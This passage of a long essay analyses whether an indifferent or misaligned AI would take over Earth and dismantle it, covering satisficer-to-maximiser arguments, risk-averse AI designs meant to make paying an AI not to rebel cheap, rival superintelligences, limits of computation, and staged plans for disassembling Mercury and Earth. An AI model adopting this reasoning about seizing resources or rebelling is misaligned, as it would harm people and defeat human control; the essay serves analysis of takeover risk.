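Yudkowsky next argues that a "good enough" AI might build an expected-utility maximiser, just as a very lazy person might find that creating tireless genies to serve him was the laziest option. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* explains why. Suppose an AI will settle for an expected nine paperclips. A maximiser with the same utility function would on average make at least as many paperclips as the AI would, so the AI may find it easier to reach nine by rewriting itself as a maximiser than by working out a complicated plan.

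One commenter there illustrates this with a game show. Sally wants an expected nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she gets ten if she turns those down. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5. To reach her target, she has to become a maximiser before the toss, because she would then hold out for ten and could expect nine.

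The argument is weaker when the AI is already on course to reach its target. Becoming a maximiser and staying as it is would then both be good enough, and the rule doesn't determine which it does. That isn't very reassuring, because the rule also gives the AI no reason to avoid building a helper that carries on after the target is met. The danger probably depends on how hard the target is to meet. There are many harmless ways to make nine paperclips, but there may be few to meet a target that strains the AI's abilities.

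This argument applies less to an AI whose goal has a built-in ceiling. An AI that wants an expected nine paperclips would be satisfied by a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because that averages out at ten. An AI that never counts more than nine paperclips in any outcome would see almost no value in that gamble and would simply make nine. It already maximises a capped quantity, and it gains nothing by removing the cap. Bostrom's problem of endless checking still applies to it.

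*Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* takes another approach, with algorithms designed to make the expected value of some variable equal a target. Such an AI fails if it overshoots the target, just as it does if it falls short. But this limits only that variable, and the AI might still use up a planet to hit its target exactly.

Yudkowsky's remaining argument is that one unbounded component is enough. Training might give an AI a goal with a hundred unplanned parts, and he thinks that at least one of them would probably always benefit from a little more energy. If the AI adds the parts together, its goal has the form

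U = B + εL,

where B is the total from all the parts that can be fully satisfied, L grows with resources, and ε is some small positive number. Once B is as high and as secure as it can be, only εL can still improve. The AI then wants Earth even if ε is a trillionth of a trillionth.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that losing Earth would not set back any of the other parts. If one of them gave even slight weight to living people, that could outweigh εL when ε is so small. A messy goal with a hundred parts is more likely to include an unbounded part, but it is also more likely to include one that happens to value something on Earth.

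Yudkowsky also thinks that a goal covering everything the AI can model is simpler than one with added limits on space, time and effort, and that training would therefore tend to produce the unlimited one. Nobody has measured this for goals like these.

### Designing an AI that can be satisfied

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to have sharply diminishing returns from money, computing power and other resources. The ideal is

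u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth and α sets how quickly further wealth loses its value. The function always rises but never reaches 1, so it has both diminishing returns and a ceiling.

Risk aversion greatly lowers the payment needed to dissuade an AI from attempting a takeover. Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, asked the interviewer Rob Wiblin to imagine an AI that values every extra dollar equally and has an even chance of taking over a world economy worth about a quadrillion dollars. Someone would have to offer it more than $500 trillion not to try. If the AI is instead risk-averse, with an α of 0.01 per dollar, Forethought calculates that about $394 is enough, even if the AI thinks it has only a 51 percent chance of being paid. If α is ten thousand times smaller, the payment rises to $3.94 million, which might still be affordable.

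The design also avoids some of the instability of "good enough" rules. An AI with this goal is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, so it is immune to the circular trades that Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to eliminate. It also wouldn't start gambling just because it expected many similar choices, since if it dislikes each of several independent gambles, it also dislikes the whole series.

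Forethought concedes that the method fails once an AI is confident enough that it could rebel successfully. An AI that sees a 99.9 percent chance of success in rebelling and a 99 percent chance that people will keep their word will rebel, whatever they offer. An AI able to take planets apart might well be that confident, so risk aversion mainly protects against earlier AIs. Forethought hopes those AIs could help align the later ones.

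A low ceiling could still matter for a very powerful AI. With α at 0.01, an AI that already has $10,000 is within about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of the most value it can ever get. Everything else in the universe would add no more than that. The AI would still take Earth if doing so had no drawbacks, but almost any drawback or any trace of concern for people would change its decision. In the inequality V − C > W + P, the ceiling makes V so small that even tiny values of the other terms can outweigh it.

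A reader commenting in Forethought's newsletter argues that AIs need diminishing returns so that they don't finish a task and then use up the world's resources to be sure they measured it correctly. Bostrom's paperclip maker keeps checking even though its returns diminish steeply, which shows that an AI also needs a reason to stop.

The harder problem is getting such a goal into an AI. A sceptical commenter on *Risk averse AIs*, an online discussion of the proposal, finds it strange to expect that developers could make a superintelligence want paperclips cautiously if they couldn't stop it wanting to fill the universe with them. Forethought answers that risk aversion is an easier target, because many different values of α would work and a developer can calculate exactly which choice between two gambles to reward.

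Early results are mixed. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found that training could make language models of 9 to 31 billion parameters risk-averse in situations unlike those they were trained on, but left open whether the models' preferences were coherent enough for anyone to buy their cooperation. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much expected value models would give up to avoid risk. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5 percent at the lowest stakes and roughly 15 percent at $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10 to 24 percent, while the smaller open models Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed close to risk-neutral.

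The trend in the larger models is in the right direction, but their risk aversion is still slight. An AI that valued an even chance at the universe at only 15 percent less than its expected value would still want a guaranteed share of more than 40 percent to give up that chance. Forethought reports that risk aversion learned at low stakes carries over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. No one can safely test this by giving an AI a real chance to take over the world.

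Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* makes a related proposal for AIs that have already developed unintended wants. Developers should consider granting wants that take little to satisfy, as long as they haven't caught the AI behaving dangerously, because refusing would needlessly make it an opponent. This works only if the wants remain easy to satisfy, and an AI worried about keeping what it has may come to need more.

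### Rivals, known and unknown

Fear of rivals could lead an AI to expand even if its goal required few resources. *Prediction*, an essay arguing that any uncontrollable AI would turn Earth into a giant computer, gives the example of an AI that wants to make as many "squiggles" (worthless little shapes) as possible. Before making any, the AI would want to be sure that no other superintelligence, on Earth or in space, could outsmart it. It could never be completely sure, so more computing power would always be of some use. The essay concludes that the AI might put off making squiggles for millions or even billions of years, and that the same reasoning applies to any goal without a deadline.

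This resembles Bostrom's example of an AI that endlessly checks for faulty paperclips, except that this AI is guarding against rivals. Even a small drawback could stop either one. Suppose the AI thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that a dangerous rival exists, and Earth's matter would raise its chance of beating that rival by one in a million. Taking Earth would then raise its overall chance of success by only one in a trillion. An AI with an unlimited goal might take Earth for that gain, but an AI that has already achieved as much as its goal allows would do so only if there were almost no drawback.

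Expansion can also be dangerous for the AI. One commenter on *Prediction* points out that adding computing matter raises the chance that some part of it will malfunction and revolt. Extra computing also gives off heat, which Dyson suggested astronomers look for. An AI that feared an older and stronger rival might have good reason to limit its size and the heat it gives off.

If there are several known rivals rather than one dominant AI, Earth's fate may depend on the greediest AI that the others fail to stop. If each of 100 AIs independently had a 1 percent chance of being insatiable, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one was. With 500 AIs, the chance would be over 99 percent. But AIs are unlikely to be independent. If all 500 were copies of one model with the same goals, the chance would still be 1 percent. An insatiable AI would also have to overcome the others, and any of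 them with something to lose would have a reason to stop it.

*Prediction* argues that this kind of balance can't last. People cooperate because they have different skills, but an AI with enough computing power could acquire any skill it lacked, so it would gain nothing by leaving a rival even a small share. The strongest AI would pull further ahead until only one remained. This argument leaves out the risk that a war could destroy much of what the AIs were fighting over, and that the one that started it might lose. Salamon points out that a party with diminishing returns would rather have half the universe for certain than toss a coin for all of it. AIs like that could agree to divide everything up, and if none of them cared about the people on Earth, the planet would just be part of one AI's share.

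## What Earth offers in matter, energy and cooling

Whether Earth is worth taking depends partly on which resource an AI would run short of first. Many things it might want, from digits of pi to better plans, require computing, so a very large computer is a useful test case. Such a computer needs matter for its parts, energy to run and somewhere to send its waste heat, because all the energy it uses ends up as heat.

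According to Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021), the world's computers used only about one five-millionth of the energy in the sunlight reaching Earth. If exponential growth continued, they would need more power than the whole biosphere uses within roughly a century.

### Energy and erased bits

The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat a computer must give off when it erases one bit of information:

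E = kT ln 2.

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 3 K, about the temperature of empty space, it is a hundredth of that.

Seth Lloyd explains why there is a minimum in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). Physical laws don't merge two distinct states of an isolated system into one. If a computer sets a bit to 0 whatever it was before, the information about its old value must go either into another bit or into the random motion of molecules, which is heat. Turning a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0 loses no information, so it doesn't have to give off any minimum amount of heat. The mathematician John von Neumann was therefore wrong when he speculated that every logical operation must give off this much heat.

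Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. An AI that used all of it to erase bits at 300 K could erase at most 6 × 10³⁷ bits per second. With the Sun's whole output, 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, the limit would be 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second.

### How fast matter can compute

Lloyd also asked how fast one kilogram of matter could compute. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a distinguishably different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. It therefore can't perform more than 2E/πħ operations a second. If all the energy in a kilogram of mass, 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, went into computing, the limit would be 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

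Lloyd doesn't expect anyone to build this. To use all its possible memory as well, the computer would have to turn its matter into energy, and he compares the result to a thermonuclear explosion. For ordinary matter, he estimates about 10⁴⁰ operations a second per kilogram, because a kilogram has around 10²⁵ atomic nuclei and a bit stored in each could flip about 10¹⁵ times a second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers Lloyd's upper limit by a factor of a thousand to a billion, but even that would make little difference to the comparison.

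| Limit | Per second |
|---|---|
| Bits erased at 300 K with the sunlight Earth intercepts | 6 × 10³⁷ |
| Bits erased at 300 K with the Sun's whole output | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Operations by Earth's mass as ordinary matter | 6 × 10⁶⁴ |
| Operations by Earth's mass at Lloyd's upper limit | 3 × 10⁷⁵ |

If every operation erased a bit, six grams of ordinary matter computing at Lloyd's rate would use up all the sunlight that Earth intercepts, and about 13,000 tonnes would use up the Sun's entire output. An AI with computers like that would run out of energy long before matter, and would want Earth's matter mainly to build solar collectors and radiators.

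Cooling is just as serious a limit. Lloyd calculates that one kilogram computing at his upper limit would need 4 × 10²⁶ watts just to get rid of its errors, even if it made only one error in ten billion operations. That is slightly more than the Sun gives out. Larger computers are also harder to cool, because their volume grows faster than the surface from which they shed heat. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* considers a solid ball that gives off as much heat per cubic metre as a human brain and cools only from its surface. The ball would melt if its radius were more than about 2 kilometres, even if its material could withstand 3,600 K. Pumped coolant and large external radiators would allow a bigger machine, but they take up room and matter.

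Earth has no special advantage as a place to dump heat. Its oceans could absorb only a little over a second's worth of the Sun's output before reaching boiling point, and after that the heat would still have to go into space.

### What reversible computing would change

In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer could carry out any computation without erasing anything. It keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and clears its memory by running the calculation backwards. This takes extra memory and time, but Landauer's minimum no longer applies to each step.

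Some energy is still lost to correcting errors, because turning several possible wrong states into one right one erases information. These errors become much rarer in the cold. If an energy barrier of height B keeps a bit in place, the chance that heat will flip it is proportional to e^(−B/kT), which shrinks very quickly as the temperature T falls.

Computers also lose energy to something like friction. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, point out that in the most realistic models of computing, an operation dissipates less energy the more slowly the computer performs it. An AI can therefore save energy by running slowly, but it needs more hardware to do the same amount of computation in the same time.

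*Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* gives the example of a solid ball of components called quantum dots. At full speed, the ball could have a radius of at most 470 metres. At 3 percent of full speed, it would produce a thousandth of the heat per cubic metre, so it could have a radius of 470 kilometres. The larger ball would contain a billion times as much matter and do about 30 million times as much computing.

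On these assumptions, each component's power use falls with the square of its speed. If an AI spreads a fixed supply of power over more and more components, the best total it can achieve is

computing ∝ √(matter × power).

Doubling either the matter or the power, while keeping the other fixed, gives 41 percent more computing. The formula holds only while friction is the main loss and the AI can keep everything cool. About 13,000 tonnes of ordinary processors working at Lloyd's rate could use up the Sun's entire output. With reversible processors, an AI would still benefit from adding a whole planet's worth, which would give it more reason to want Earth's matter.

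### Planet-sized computers

A few writers have sketched a computer the size of a planet, though engineers have no plans for one. In *Matrioshka Brains*, Bradbury (1999) proposed computers built as shells around a star, or away from any star if they had another large source of power. They are named after Russian nesting dolls. According to daviddarling.info, the innermost shell runs on starlight, and each shell further out runs on heat from the one inside it. In *Matrioshka Brain*, an article in an undergraduate physics journal, Eddison, Marsden and colleagues (2017) calculated that such a structure could generate 9 × 10¹⁸ times the power of the leading supercomputer of the time, but would need more resources than are currently available.

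The outer shells are useful because erasing a bit takes less energy in the cold. But a shell at a tenth of the temperature needs 10,000 times the area to radiate the same heat. Sandberg (1999) calculated in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* that a single shell around the Sun, cooled only by its own radiation, would erase the most bits at about 6 K. Its radius would be 629 light-hours, more than a hundred times Neptune's distance from the Sun, which Sandberg called far too large to be practical. If an AI built the shell from all the matter outside the Sun other than hydrogen and helium, the shell would have about 30 milligrams of material per square metre.

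A "Jupiter brain" is a more compact design, a single computer the size of a planet or larger. Sandberg's version, which he named Zeus, is a ball of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times Earth's mass. It runs at 4 K on power from fusion reactors outside its shield. At that temperature, in surroundings at 3 K, its surface can radiate only about 10 billion watts, roughly the output of ten large power stations. Nearly all of the ball is optical wiring, and the processors form an outer layer about 1,350 metres thick.

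Sandberg estimates that Zeus could perform up to 10⁴⁹ operations a second, over 70 times as many as the Sun's entire output could power at 300 K if every operation erased a bit. But Zeus can erase only 2.6 × 10³² bits a second, so at full speed no more than about one operation in 40 quadrillion can erase a bit. Zeus would therefore need almost perfectly reversible computing, and nobody has built a large machine that comes close.

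His other solar-system design, Uranos, is a Dyson swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun. It runs on 3 × 10²⁵ watts, less than a tenth of the Sun's output, and performs up to 10⁵¹ operations a second. This is only 100 times as many as Zeus performs, but Uranos can erase about 30 trillion times as many bits. Building it uses all the matter in the solar system outside the Sun except hydrogen and helium, including Earth.

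Bostrom's 2003 paper on whether we are living in a computer simulation cites a lower estimate from Bradbury, that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10⁴² operations a second, assuming only nanotechnology already designed on paper. Bostrom estimated that such a machine could simulate the entire mental history of humankind in one second with less than a millionth of its processing power.

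Even this machine couldn't erase a bit with every operation if it were a solid ball the size of Earth, because its surface would have to be about 6,900 K, hotter than the Sun's, to get rid of the heat. It would have to compute mostly reversibly or spread out much further.

### Earth's share of the solar system

| Resource | Earth's share |
|---|---|
| All mass in the solar system | About 3 parts in a million |
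| Mass of the planets | About 0.2 percent |
| Matter outside the Sun other than hydrogen and helium | About 3.5 percent |
| The Sun's light | About 1 part in 2 billion |

The third figure uses Sandberg's estimate of 1.7 × 10²⁶ kilograms of this matter, about 28 times Earth's mass. Earth looks much more valuable on this measure because Jupiter and Saturn are mostly hydrogen and helium, which are good fusion fuel but poor building materials.

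Earth is about a third iron by mass and almost a third oxygen, and most of the rest is silicon and magnesium. These elements would be useful for solar collectors, frames and electronics. But Earth would be a poor source of carbon for Zeus, because carbon makes up well under 1 percent of the planet. Sandberg suggests getting it from the cores of gas giants or from the Sun.

If the formula for slow reversible computers holds, an AI would gain far more computing from Earth's matter than from the sunlight that reaches Earth. If the AI already had all the Sun's other light and all the other heavy matter outside the Sun, adding Earth's matter would increase its computing by about 1.8 percent, while adding Earth's sunlight would increase it by about one part in four billion. Although taking the planet apart requires energy, such an AI would have a reason to do it instead of just shading Earth to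 collect its sunlight.

Earth could also provide fuel. Fusing all the deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) in the oceans would release about as much energy as the Sun gives out in half a day. If an AI could turn any matter completely into energy, the planet would yield about 44 million years of the Sun's output. Sandberg mentions feeding matter into tiny black holes and collecting the radiation they give off as a possible way to do this, but he calls it somewhat speculative.

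All of this is small compared with what is in the Sun. The Sun has 333,000 times Earth's mass, and between 1 and 2 percent of it is heavier than helium, which amounts to more than 4,000 Earths. If an AI could extract this material, Earth's share of the solar system's available heavy matter would fall from 3.5 percent to less than 0.03 percent.

An AI with reversible computers would have a strong reason to take matter from the Sun, since it would need mass to build computers more than it needed energy to run them. Lifting the Sun's matter against its gravity would take at least as much energy as the Sun gives out in 20 million years. The Sun's own hydrogen could supply that energy, because fusing one kilogram of it releases enough to lift more than 3,000 kilograms off the Sun's surface. The harder problems are building enough machinery and getting rid of the heat.

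The AI might also want to stop the Sun from burning its fuel, though how urgent this is depends on the AI's technology. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that a star like the Sun turns only about 0.07 percent of its mass into light and other radiation over its lifetime. An AI able to turn any matter into energy would therefore lose very little by letting the Sun shine, while one that relied on fusion would be losing its best fuel. If the AI put the Sun out to save that fuel, Earth would freeze even if the AI never touched the planet.

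### Using resources now or later

An AI might also gather resources and save them for later. Sandberg and colleagues argue that a civilisation trying to do as much computing as possible should spend most of its energy in the very distant future, because the universe cools as it expands and Landauer's minimum falls with the temperature. They call this waiting "aestivation", the summer equivalent of hibernation, and suggest it as a reason we see no aliens.

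The radiation that fills space is now at about 3 K. In about 1.4 trillion years, it will have cooled to its final temperature, around 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K, and one joule will be enough to erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that turning Earth's mass alone into energy and using it then would power more computing than doing the same with the entire observable universe now.

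They accept that the real gain would be smaller, because heat leaves so slowly near the final temperature that a computer the size of a galaxy supercluster would have to wait about 100 quadrillion years after each erasure. They consider a temperature of about 10⁻⁸ K more realistic. The universe will reach it in around 270 billion years, and a joule could then erase about 300 million times as many bits as it can now.

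Bennett and colleagues reply that a civilisation can erase bits today without giving up anything later. Erasing bits uses up order, meaning how far the civilisation's matter and energy are from being completely mixed. If it has a hot object and a cold one, it can run an engine on the heat flowing between them, use the engine to erase bits, and put the waste heat into the cold object instead of out into space. It uses one bit of order to erase one bit of error, whatever the temperature of space. It can keep doing this until everything it controls is at the same temperature.

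After that, waiting can help. The number of bits that a warm object at temperature T₁ can erase by cooling to the temperature of space, T₂, is proportional to

T₁/T₂ − 1 − ln(T₁/T₂).

For an object at 300 K, this comes to about 94 when space is at 3 K and about 9,990 when space is at 0.03 K. Waiting yields over 100 times as much. A civilisation that cools the object immediately, and afterwards uses each tiny further drop in temperature, gains almost nothing extra because the differences are too small to do much work.

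But Bennett and colleagues suggest that a civilisation could get around even this by building a large insulated container around some of the radiation in space today and using it later as a separate object at a different temperature. It could keep doing so until it ran out of matter for containers. They conclude that the cooling of the universe is another reason to control as much matter as possible, including inert matter with no other use. They say their model is crude and that a more realistic picture of the expanding universe might change the result.

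The reply seems stronger on the physics, since Sandberg and colleagues assume that a computer has to send its waste heat into space. For Earth, the disagreement is mostly about timing. In both accounts, the civilisation gains control of matter early, while distant galaxies are still within reach. A civilisation that waits might store a planet in place for a very long time. Sandberg and colleagues also assume that it would keep control of its territory, and say it would have to limit the technology of any younger civilisation there or eventually bring that civilisation into its own system. An indifferent AI could instead kill the people and keep the planet, which would be easier.

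## How a planet could be taken apart, and which would go first

Before an AI could use Earth's matter for computers or solar collectors, it would have to lift that matter out of Earth's gravity. The least energy that could do this is the planet's gravitational binding energy. For a ball of even density, it is

U = 3GM²/5R,

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the ball's mass and R is its radius. The formula adds up the work of peeling the ball layer by layer and carrying each layer far away. The outer layers take the most energy per kilogram, because the whole planet is still pulling on them.

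The formula gives 2.2 × 10³² joules for Earth. The real figure is about 2.5 × 10³² because Earth is densest at its core, so more of its mass starts deep down. This averages 42 million joules per kilogram, about the energy released by burning a kilogram of petrol.

### The energy bill

The Sun gives out this much energy in 7.5 days. The sunlight that Earth intercepts would take about 45 million years to supply it, even if the AI captured and used all of that light. At humanity's present rate of energy use, about 2 × 10¹³ watts, using this much energy would take 400 billion years.

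Most fuels on Earth would also supply far too little energy. Fusing all the deuterium in the oceans would release about 1.6 × 10³¹ joules, roughly 6 percent of the energy needed to take Earth apart. Splitting all the uranium and thorium in the continental crust might release about the same amount.

Ordinary hydrogen is an exception, because the oceans contain enough of it to release about 400 times Earth's binding energy. *Xenology* (Freitas, 1979) mentions a similar contrast found by Darol Froman of the Los Alamos laboratory, who calculated that the oceans' deuterium couldn't push Earth free of the Sun's gravity but their ordinary hydrogen could. But ordinary hydrogen fuses extremely slowly even in the centre of the Sun, and designers of fusion power plants don't plan to use it.

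An AI that mastered this would still have to get rid of the heat. If lifting the planet's matter produced as much waste heat as useful work, Earth's surface at 2,000 K, hot enough to melt most rock, would take about 17,000 years to radiate that heat away.

An AI couldn't take Earth apart using only the sunlight Earth receives. Unless it could fuse ordinary hydrogen, it would first need a very large power source in space, most likely a Dyson swarm.

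### Spinning a planet apart

In 1966, Dyson proposed taking a planet apart by spinning it faster until material flies off its equator. As Freitas describes it, the builders would lay conducting cables along the planet's lines of latitude and run a current through them to create a strong magnetic field. A stream of orbiting generators would then push against the field, each transferring some of its orbital momentum to the planet and making it spin a little faster. A planet the size of Earth would start to shed material once it turned faster than about once every 100 minutes.

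Dyson said in a 1998 interview with Web of Stories, *The Dyson sphere*, that he got the idea from the science fiction writer Olaf Stapledon.

Freitas estimates that spinning Earth up to that speed would take 4 × 10³⁰ joules. That looks about ten times too low, since Earth's mass and size imply roughly 4 × 10³¹ joules, a sixth of the binding energy. The AI would have to supply the other five-sixths while the planet came apart.

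Freitas also considers rockets that fire sideways along the equator, and an explosion, perhaps from an antimatter asteroid 6 kilometres wide. An explosion would scatter the matter the AI wanted to collect. He calls the energy for all this "no problem" for a civilisation that commands its star's whole output. That is true, but a civilisation would have to build the collectors before it had that much energy.

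### Mercury in 31 years

The best-known plan for building them is in Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). They were writing about why we see no aliens, and wanted to show that a civilisation could easily get enough power to send probes to every galaxy within reach. They assume that within the next few millennia people will be able to copy anything nature does, including self-replication, and to automate any task. Their timetable starts only when the machinery exists.

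The easiest design, they write, takes material from Mercury and puts the solar collectors at about Mercury's distance from the Sun, where sunlight is nearly seven times as strong as at Earth. Mercury is also about 70 percent metal. Half its mass, spread over a sphere around the Sun at that distance, would make an iron sheet half a millimetre thick.

The plan is a loop. Solar panels on Mercury power machines that dig up material and launchers that throw it into space. Factories there turn the material into collectors, which beam power back to Mercury so that the machines can dig and launch more. Armstrong and Sandberg make five assumptions:

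1. A third of the light that hits the collectors reaches Mercury as usable power.
2. The first power source is one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
3. A tenth of the power goes into lifting material. The rest goes into breaking chemical bonds and processing, or is lost.
4. Turning material into working collectors in the right orbit takes five years.
5. Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

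They calculate that Mercury would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years.

The speed is less surprising given how much energy each collector receives. At Mercury's distance, a square metre of collector receives about 9,000 watts, of which about 300 go into lifting material. A kilogram needs about 9 million joules to escape from Mercury, so each square metre can lift enough material for another in less than three days. In the first five years, the original square kilometre lifts enough for about 670 more square kilometres.

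A simplified version of the calculation, which keeps the lifting cost at 9 million joules per kilogram throughout, gives 36 years instead of 31. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change | Years to take Mercury apart |
|---|---|
| None | 36 |
| Processing takes 6 months | 6 |
| Processing takes 10 years | 63 |
| Processing takes 500 years | About 1,700 |
| Only a hundredth of the power lifts material | 59 |
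| The first array covers 1,000 square kilometres | 29 |

Processing time has the most effect on how long disassembly takes. The 500-year case takes its figure from a self-replicating probe that Freitas designed in 1980, which weighed 500 tonnes and needed 500 years to copy itself. Even at that pace, Mercury would be gone in an astronomically short time, though the wait would matter greatly to anyone living on Earth. Wasting ten times as much of the lifting power adds only 23 years. In *The far future of intelligent life*, a talk on the same work, Armstrong says that even an inefficient loop is enough.

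### Self-copying machines, wear and heat

It is much less certain that anyone can build the loop. No factory makes all its own parts from raw rock, and small gaps would matter at this scale. If 1 percent of the collectors' mass had to come from Earth, perhaps as computer chips, the AI would have to ship more than the mass of the oceans. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that nature already has self-replicators, such as the acorn, which they describe as a solar-powered machine that builds a giant factory for making acorns. But acorns need soil, air and rain to grow. NASA also designed a self-replicating lunar factory in 1980, which nobody has built. An AI far better than people at engineering might well solve this, but the 31 years don't include the time that would take.

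Wear on Mercury's solar collectors would add less than a year to construction if they lost 8 percent of their power each year, the rate that Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) assumes for cheap silicon solar cells in Earth orbit. The delay would be short because the swarm would grow much faster than it decayed. But the AI would have to keep replacing or recycling a large part of the swarm every decade, indefinitely.

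Heat is a more serious objection to the 31-year figure. The blogger thequantummilkman points out in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that by the end, much of the Sun's output would be going to Mercury. If all of it turned into heat there, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 K to radiate it away. The most heat-resistant material known melts at around 4,000 K.

Thequantummilkman assumes that half the power goes into lifting material and half becomes heat on the planet. If the surface can be as hot as 4,000 K, taking Mercury apart takes at least 53 years. At 2,000 K, around the melting point of Mercury's rock and metal, it takes about 850 years, and at 1,000 K it takes nearly 14,000. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that only a tenth of the power goes into lifting. If all the rest became heat on the planet, these times would be nine times as long.

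The AI might find ways to release the heat away from the planet's surface. Thequantummilkman suggests throwing material a few hundred metres up for passing spacecraft to scoop, so that the impact heats the spacecraft instead of the ground. Dyson's generators would also operate partly away from the surface.

But the AI may not need all of Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg say the most likely collector is an iron film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts. Enough film to surround the Sun at Mercury's distance would weigh a thousandth as much as Mercury. Lifting it would take less than 0.2 percent of the planet's binding energy, and Mercury's surface, at 1,000 K, would radiate the heat away in about 23 years. The struts and generators would add to these figures.

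Catching most of the Sun's light might therefore take decades, even if taking whole planets apart takes millennia. With a finished swarm and Armstrong and Sandberg's efficiencies, an AI could supply Earth's binding energy in about seven and a half months. But if lifting the material produced as much heat as work, Earth would need 17,000 years to radiate that heat away at 2,000 K. A swarm that left no gap for Earth would cut off the planet's sunlight long before then.

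### Which bodies would go first

Small bodies are much easier to take apart than large ones.

| Body | Mass (Earth = 1) | Average energy per kilogram | Total, as time of the Sun's whole output | Sunlight per square metre (Earth = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid belt | 0.0004 | Under 0.1 million joules | Under a second | About 0.14 |
| Moon | 0.012 | 1.7 million joules | 5 minutes | 1 |
| Mercury | 0.055 | 5.5 million joules | 79 minutes | 6.7 |
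| Mars | 0.11 | 7.6 million joules | 3.5 hours | 0.43 |
| Earth | 1 | 42 million joules | 7.5 days | 1 |
| Jupiter | 318 | 1,100 million joules | About 170 years | 0.04 |

The asteroids need the least energy per kilogram to dismantle, and they can shed heat easily because they are spread out. Together they have less than a hundredth of Mercury's mass, but that would be enough for a swarm of thin film. Their main drawback is that they get little sunlight. Thequantummilkman suggests digging on Mercury until the planet gets too hot, then moving to the asteroids with the machinery already built.

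*Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) argues for using Mars rather than Mercury because Mars is easier to reach, has better surface conditions and offers materials for more kinds of collector. It acknowledges that a collector at Mars's distance from the Sun would have to be much larger to gather the same power. It gives a factor of 23, though the planets' average distances imply about 15. Mars's advantages matter most to builders who keep sending equipment from Earth. An AI that sends one self-copying factory needs to make the difficult trip to Mercury only once, and then has stronger sunlight for as long as it builds.

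The Moon is only a few days' flight away and gets the same sunlight as Earth, with no clouds or air to block it. For an AI with factories on Earth, it might be the best place to test the machinery before sending it farther.

Jupiter is by far the hardest planet to take apart, but it contains its own fuel. Its deuterium alone could release roughly ten times its binding energy, whereas the deuterium in Earth's oceans could supply only 6 percent of Earth's binding energy. Freitas describes a proposal for satellites that dip into a giant planet's atmosphere, scoop up hydrogen and fuse it to power the climb out. An AI with good fusion reactors could start on Jupiter without waiting for a Dyson swarm, although dismantling the whole planet would take far longer than dismantling any of the rocky bodies.

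If the order depended only on the energy needed to take each body apart, the asteroids, the Moon, Mercury and Mars would all go before Earth. But Earth is the only one of these bodies that has any mines, power stations or chip factories.

### Leaving for space or starting here

A common reply to the claim that an AI would use up Earth is that it would go to space instead. Almost all the sunlight and matter in the solar system is elsewhere, much of that matter is easier to lift than Earth's, and nobody lives there to interfere. Industry on Earth also runs into limits on heat and energy that barely exist in space. If the AI would get nearly everything it wants elsewhere, it seems odd for it to bother with Earth.

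This is probably right about where most of the growth would happen, but an AI built on Earth would have to make its first collectors, launchers and factories from what is here, so it might not leave Earth alone. A square kilometre of collectors, using Armstrong and Sandberg's figure for their weight, would weigh about 3,900 tonnes. Lifting that to low Earth orbit would take 26 launches of SpaceX's Starship rocket, if each carries the 150 tonnes that Forethought expects, and flying on to Mercury and landing there would need much more fuel. Armstrong guessed that the whole world could set up such an array in about 15 years if it wanted to.

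An AI that needed to send only one seed to Mercury might do relatively little damage on Earth. It would need rockets, a few factories and some years without interference, and its industry on Mercury could then outgrow everything on Earth. This is the best version of the argument that Earth would be left intact, but it depends on the seed working early and on the AI not building more on Earth first to speed things up.

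An AI might well want to expand its industry on Earth first. The sunlight that reaches Earth carries more than 8,000 times as much power as humanity now uses. If the AI's industry started at humanity's present scale and doubled every year, it could grow for about 13 years before it needed more power than that. During those years the AI could design better seeds, build more of them and launch them faster. Its machinery would also spread over the land and sea, which could kill people and most other living things while leaving the planet itself almost whole.

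The AI could also do both at once, sending a seed to Mercury as soon as it could while building on Earth. Machines on Mercury wouldn't need the same rock or sunlight as machines on Earth, so the two projects would compete only in their early stages, for launchers, chips and skilled robots. An AI that cared about speed would divide these in whatever way made the two projects' combined output grow fastest.

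An indifferent AI would therefore most likely use Earth's surface and industry first, then small bodies and the Sun's light, and the bulk of Earth much later, if at all. People could die in the first stage, thousands of years before anything took the planet apart. If the seed's growth overtook Earth's very early, the AI would have less use for Earth, but it would have no reason to spare the planet as long as its industry there produced more than it used.

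### Data centres in orbit

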